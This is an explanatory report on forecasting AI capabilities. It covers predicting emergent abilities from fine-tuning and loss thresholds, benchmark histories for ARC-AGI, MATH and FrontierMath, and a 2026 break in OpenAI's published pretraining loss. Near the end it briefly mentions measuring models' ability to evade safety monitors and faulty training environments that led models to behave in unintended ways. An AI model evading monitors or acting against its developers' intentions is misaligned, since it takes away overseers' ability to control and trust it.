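Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, make the ability appear early by giving weak models extra training on the test task, which is called fine-tuning. They describe the score with a flat line that bends upwards:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and A is how fast it rises as the loss falls further. If B is 25%, E is 2.2 and A is 50 points per unit of loss, a model with a loss of 2.4 scores 25% and one with a loss of 2.0 scores 35%.

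Fine-tuning moves E towards weaker models, and more examples move it further. The team fine-tuned versions of a three-billion-parameter model on different numbers of examples and plotted how E changed. They then extended the curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave a prediction for larger models without fine-tuning. These are the farthest successful predictions:

| Benchmark | Task | Compute at which ability appeared, compared with the models used |
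|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School maths word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

If a developer quadruples its training compute every year, these figures amount to between six months and a little over a year of warning. All four abilities had already appeared in larger models, so the team knew the right predictions. They also predicted that models in the Llama 2 series would start to succeed on APPS, a harder programming test, at around 325 billion parameters. They couldn't check this because the largest model in the series had 70 billion.

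The method also assumes that future models will differ mainly in size and amount of training. A new kind of training, such as the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, could make an ability appear much sooner.

### Loss thresholds

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly tested models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters as they trained on the same text. On MMLU, on a Chinese exam, and on English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, all three models scored near chance until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores rose. Models of different sizes with the same loss had about the same scores. On MMLU and the Chinese exam, the rise also appeared in the probability the models assigned to the correct answer.

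A developer who knows the threshold and can predict the loss of the next model can predict when it will start to succeed. But someone has to find the threshold first, normally by training a model that crosses it. The number 2.2 also applies only to this team's text and tokens. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that models trained on the same data have the same abilities at the same loss, even if their designs differ. Companies change their data between models, so they can't rely on an old threshold.

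Even with similar data, scores on many tasks don't improve smoothly as loss falls. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). Scores on the others jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another, which used more answer options.

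Some trends may seem to be missing because researchers didn't tune their small models carefully. Lourie and colleagues found that the loss of small models depends strongly on training settings such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they saw no usable trend. With 64 combinations the trend was clear, and with 256 it accurately predicted the loss of larger models.

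Researchers have also looked inside models for parts that form before an ability becomes visible. Barez and colleagues warn that nearly all the evidence for these early signs comes from researchers who studied the finished model first and then searched its earlier versions. The fine-tuning results have a similar weakness. None of these measures has yet produced a confirmed, published warning of a major jump on a well-known benchmark.

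### ARC-AGI, 2019 to 2026

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced ARC in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles fairly easy. The benchmark, later renamed ARC-AGI, became well known as a test that language models couldn't pass:

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
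| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 2020 | Best contest entry, a hand-built search program | About 20% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, answering directly | 5% |
| June 2024 | GPT-4o, with thousands of attempts per puzzle | 43% |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 18% |
| December 2024 | Preview version of o3 | 76% to 88% |

The June 2024 result came from Ryan Greenblatt, who had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the example grids. This was a practical use of the many-attempts measure, which rose six months before o3. The result showed that language models could often find the rule, but rarely on the first try. GPT-4o's direct answers were too poor to reveal this ability. The result was still a weak warning of o3, because much of the success came from Greenblatt's method of checking the programs.

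The rise from 5% to 18% in September was this benchmark's first sign that reasoning models were different, and it gave three months' warning.

The final jump looks larger than it was. For the higher score, OpenAI's system produced 1,024 answers per puzzle, and the company had trained that version on ARC's public puzzles. The o3 model it released in April 2025 scored about 53% at most, which is still ten times GPT-4o's score from a year earlier.

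Chollet's team launched a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The released version of o3 scored about 3% on it. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 85%. In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games whose rules the player has to discover, and the leading models scored below 1% at its launch. Designers choose puzzles that current models fail, so a new version nearly always starts close to zero. As ARC-AGI-2 showed, a low starting score is a poor guide to how models will do a year later.

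### MATH, 2021 to 2022

The MATH benchmark has 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published it in 2021, the best model scored 6.9%. They calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% if the trend with model size continued.

Jacob Steinhardt, one of those colleagues, commissioned professional forecasters that August to predict the best score as of 30 June 2022. Their median forecast was 12.7%. The actual best score was 50.3%, from Google's 540-billion-parameter Minerva model.

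Unlike the 2021 models, Google's Minerva was trained on a large amount of mathematical text, wrote out its reasoning before answering, and solved each problem many times to find its most common answer. With one attempt per problem it scored about 34%, so using the most common answer added about 17 points.

All-or-nothing scoring accounts for part of the surprise. If a typical problem took ten steps, a score of 6.9% would mean about 77% success per step, and 50.3% would mean about 93%. The 12.7% that forecasters expected would mean about 81%. Even measured per step, progress was about four times as large as they expected.

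GSM8K, an easier test, gave a short warning. By April 2022, PaLM was solving 57% of its word problems when it wrote out its steps, compared with 18% when it didn't. Wei and colleagues report that this technique helps only models with around 100 billion parameters or more, so tests on small models would have shown no benefit, and the 2021 trend with model size couldn't include its effect.

### FrontierMath Tier 4, 2025 to 2026

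Epoch AI released Tier 4 of FrontierMath in July 2025. It had about 50 research-level problems, and the best score was about 5%, or two or three problems. On so few problems, one lucky answer changes the score by 2 points. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as the Chinese news site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

The record on this test rose from 13% in October 2025 to 31% in January 2026 and 38% in March, so it didn't stay flat and then jump. A straight line through the July and March scores gains about 4 points a month and reaches 63% in September. The S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its combined scale gives 79% for the same month. Both forecasts are too low, but the curve is closer because it allows for faster gains in the middle of the range.

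Epoch AI had revised the tier by September, so the last score isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Correcting or removing faulty problems probably raised that score somewhat.

### Did people who read trends do better than experts?

The published reviews don't separate forecasters who extended trends from those who relied on other knowledge, so they give only indirect evidence of how well extending trends works. The 2021 MATH forecast suggests that trends are a poor guide while scores are near the floor. Extending the trend in model size gave a hopeless prediction, and the paid forecasters did badly too. In his 2022 review, *AI Forecasting: One Year In*, Steinhardt wrote that the results on MATH and MMLU were far out in the tail of the forecasters' predictions. He and the experts he had talked to had also expected lower scores.

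Forecasts improved once scores had risen above near zero. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own predictions for June 2023. His second review, *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023), compares them with other groups' forecasts. The public forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than he did, and both were well calibrated. A group of AI experts had similar central estimates but was probably too confident. A group of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, expected too little progress.

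The Forecasting Research Institute, which had recruited those last two groups for a tournament in 2022, published a longer comparison in 2025. It looked up how much probability each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score by June 2025 | 21% | 9% |
| Best MMLU score by June 2025 | 25% | 7% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test, by June 2025 | 44% | 20% |
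| AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 9% | 2% |

The experts did better on all four questions, though they still gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. This counts against the idea that general forecasting skill makes up for a lack of knowledge of the field. But the experts knew the trends as well as the research behind them, so the result doesn't cleanly compare expertise with trend reading. The four questions are also closely related, since the same improvement in reasoning affected several of them.

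More recent forecasts have erred in both directions. Cotra's time-horizon forecast for 2026 soon proved much too low, but she wrote in January 2026 that her forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 had been somewhat too high.

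## The 2026 break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

If some abilities appear at a particular pretraining loss, as Du and colleagues found, a company should be able to use its loss curve to anticipate them. Until recently, outsiders could not do the same, because developers almost never published their losses. OpenAI published its losses on 22 November 2026.

### The published curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reported the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models (those with pretraining but no later training) from GPT-3.5 onwards, measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company had kept out of the training data. Pachocki argues that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor, or equivalently a good predictor, on a huge amount of data. Mahoney had started his public compression contest for much the same reason.

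overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column below is e^(−log-perplexity), which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens.

| Point on the scale | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
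| Range in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The typical probability rose by only ten percentage points between the model behind the first version of ChatGPT and one that produces new mathematics. Pachocki's last entry is a rare prediction of what a given loss will bring, though "transformative capabilities" is too vague to score.

### METR's fit

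METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss figures for 13 models, excluding an unreleased internal model. In their fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The second line falls by about 0.12 in the nine months to November, a drop that would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

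Under ordinary scaling laws, each further cut in loss requires multiplying compute by a larger factor than the last. The loss curve should therefore flatten if spending grows steadily, but OpenAI's curve got steeper.

The factor of seven is less certain than the steepening itself. Techkoll reports that METR now gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The old rate also averages two very different periods. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly changed until GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Epoch AI dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022, a year before GPT-4. On those dates, the pace in 2026 is only about twice the pace between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison shows how much the factor of seven depends on the flat period.

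Some of the fall in 2026 also only recovered old ground. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025.

The 13 models are probably not independent measurements either. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, most likely because OpenAI built them on the same or very similar base models. The steep line may therefore reflect only a few pretraining runs. However, Ho and colleagues' simulated false alarms came from a program that searched for a twofold change, and chance would produce a fourfold change much less often.

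The loss curve could have warned people inside OpenAI in February, but outsiders first saw it on 22 November. By then they had already seen the mathematics produced by a model with a loss of 0.76.

### Faster research

One explanation is that better training methods now reach a lower loss with the same amount of compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured the earlier pace of such improvements by training small models with the public training recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and better model designs had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. If the two effects multiply, together they equal a 44-fold increase in compute over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

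This gives a rough baseline that a real speed-up would have to exceed. But Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and the biggest commercial models use millions of times more. Patel and Han also compared models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests, because losses can't be compared fairly when the training data differ.

AI might be helping to find the improvements. The best outside evidence on this is METR's assessment of Anthropic, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret it. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027, so he probably doesn't see it as the cause of a break in early 2026.

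If AI help is the main cause, loss should keep falling at the new pace or faster as the models improve. Other companies that use AI heavily in research should see a similar break.

### A backlog

The second explanation is that OpenAI fell behind and then caught up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI president Greg Brockman had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw also says it is common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years. If so, OpenAI would have had unused computing power as well as unused ideas.

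The timing leaves room for at least one more large run after Spud. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, and gw puts the gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 at five to six months.

From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by 0.15 in a little over three and a half years, or about 0.04 a year. If this explanation is right and the steep stretch made up for progress delayed during the flat one, 0.04 a year is the underlying pace, and the curve should return to roughly that once OpenAI has caught up. The explanation also implies that a company that never stalled should show no break.

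### An artefact

The third possibility is that the measurement changed more than the models did. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) with a vocabulary about twice as large, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.90 on 1,000 tokens of code, for a total loss of 900. A tokenizer with longer tokens splits the same code into 950 tokens. If the model predicts the code exactly as well as before, the total loss is still 900, but the log-perplexity rises to about 0.95.

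An uncorrected switch to longer tokens would therefore have hidden progress in 2024, making the flat stretch look flatter than it was, but it couldn't have caused the fall in 2026. Another switch in 2026 could have produced a fall of 0.12 by itself only if the new tokenizer split the code into about 15% more tokens. Developers normally prefer fewer tokens, because more tokens make a model slower.

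OpenAI also admits that its set of held-out code is small, but every model predicts the same code, so much of the luck in choosing it cancels out when comparing models. Testing on code rather than other text could matter more. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, and one version of that objection is that recent models do better on code simply because they train on more of it.

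In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open-weight models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, so testing on code alone probably doesn't distort the results much. This is only a partial check, because he didn't test the models on OpenAI's curve.

### Anthropic's curve

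Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. It runs from Claude 1 to the latest internal models, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic use different test data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's curve was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. This favours the backlog explanation, because the company without a long stall has the weaker break. But if AI were speeding up research everywhere, some acceleration at both companies would also be likely.

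A company can speed up sharply without AI help. nostalgebraist points out that nobody attributed OpenAI's faster ECI gains in 2024 to AI help, because coding agents weren't good enough yet. A backlog currently seems the best explanation for the sharpness and timing of OpenAI's break, though faster research may have contributed.

### Data that would separate the explanations

| New data | Faster research | Backlog | Artefact |
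|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of OpenAI's next base models | Falls by 0.156 a year or more | Slows towards 0.04 a year | No clear prediction |
| Loss plotted against training compute | Lower loss at equal compute, improving with each model | One large gain, from more compute, better methods or both, then slower gains | No lasting pattern after corrections |
| Loss per character on a larger and more varied set of new texts | Break remains | Break remains | Break shrinks or disappears |
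| Curves from other companies | Similar breaks where AI does much of the research | Breaks only where pretraining had stalled | Breaks coincide with changes of tokenizer or training data |

The first row could provide an answer fairly soon. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in five or six months at the 2026 pace, compared with about 21 months at 0.04 a year. At least two new pretraining runs are necessary, because a single model might use up the last of the backlog. Anthropic has already postponed its next pretraining run by six weeks, and a slower curve after a deliberate delay like this would be weak evidence about research.

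Raschka has asked for the plot in the second row. It would show how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs, but not who discovered the better methods. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish when its researchers first had the ideas. If most of the ideas date from 2024, AI agents can't deserve much of the credit.

### Reasoning models left no mark

Loss stayed flat through the arrival of reasoning models, the last major change in how OpenAI trained its models. Kaplan compared the published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of ECI, and Faisal gives the figures:

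| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Epoch AI's public scores for o1 and o3 are similar to Anthropic's, at 142.7 and 147.1, so the gap between the models isn't peculiar to Anthropic's version. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

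o3 beat GPT-4o by 22 points, a large gain. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 10 points with a pretraining loss 0.027 lower. At that ratio, a 22-point gain would need the loss to fall by about 0.06, which would take more than two and a half years at the pace before 2026. But OpenAI released o3 less than a year after GPT-4o.

The curve did not show this gain because pretraining loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, and because a base model has to predict each token immediately, without first working through the problem in writing. Someone with access to the curve in late 2024 would have seen no sign of the change, so the curve fails the test used for the older benchmarks.

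### Why the combined indices didn't bend

In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's pretraining loss broke from its trend while ECI and METR's MCI did not. METR had some reason to expect a break in all three, since loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence.

In their note of 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest that a model's score depends on its base model's loss and how well it uses extra output tokens. According to Techkoll's summary of their reasoning, the balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models, and both indices let models write long answers. Suppose an index rises by 14 points in each of two years. In the first year, 2 points come from lower loss and 12 from better use of long answers. In the second, 8 come from lower loss and 6 from better use of long answers. The index would rise in a straight line even though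 the loss had started to fall much faster.

This explanation works only if one source of progress slows down at about the time the other speeds up. That is plausible, because a company can move researchers and computers from reinforcement learning to pretraining. But METR offers the explanation as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Giving old and new models the same low limit on output tokens would test it directly. If the hypothesis is right, OpenAI's scores under that limit should have risen slowly until early 2026 and faster afterwards.

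ECI may also have missed the break because any company can set its record, so a speed-up at OpenAI affects the record fully only while OpenAI is in the lead.

### Loss as a basis for limits

Pachocki published the curve partly to propose what Kaplan describes as "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

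A limit on loss has a clear advantage over a limit on training compute. Better methods let a company train a stronger model with the same compute, so a compute limit allows more capable models every year. A loss limit also covers those gains. This matters in practice because Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ operations, far less than outsiders had assumed.

Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He has three objections to limiting it:

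1. It doesn't count reinforcement learning. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.
2. Companies could evade it. A developer could change its training so that the loss gets worse while the model doesn't, at almost no cost. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite, but it could be arbitrarily capable.
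3. It would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

Anthropic is also concerned that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Loss might then drop quickly as soon as the limit was lifted.

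Ivanov estimated how much the first objection matters. Among his 19 models, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, which is 52% (95% interval: 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. If the same share applied to the leading companies, a cap on loss would cut their ECI growth from 14 points a year to about 7. Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown to expect, because companies under a cap would put more effort into everything it didn't cover. He is unsure whether his result carries over to the leading companies.

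Kaplan would still share loss data, but he wants to base limits on three other measures: capability after all training, the ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first would have caught o3, but nobody can measure it until training is finished, whereas a developer can forecast loss before a large run begins. Pachocki also wanted other measurements alongside loss, so the two proposals differ mainly in how heavily they rely on loss. Both would depend on figures that only the companies can produce, and Kaplan suggests placing outside auditors inside the companies to check models that nobody else can use.
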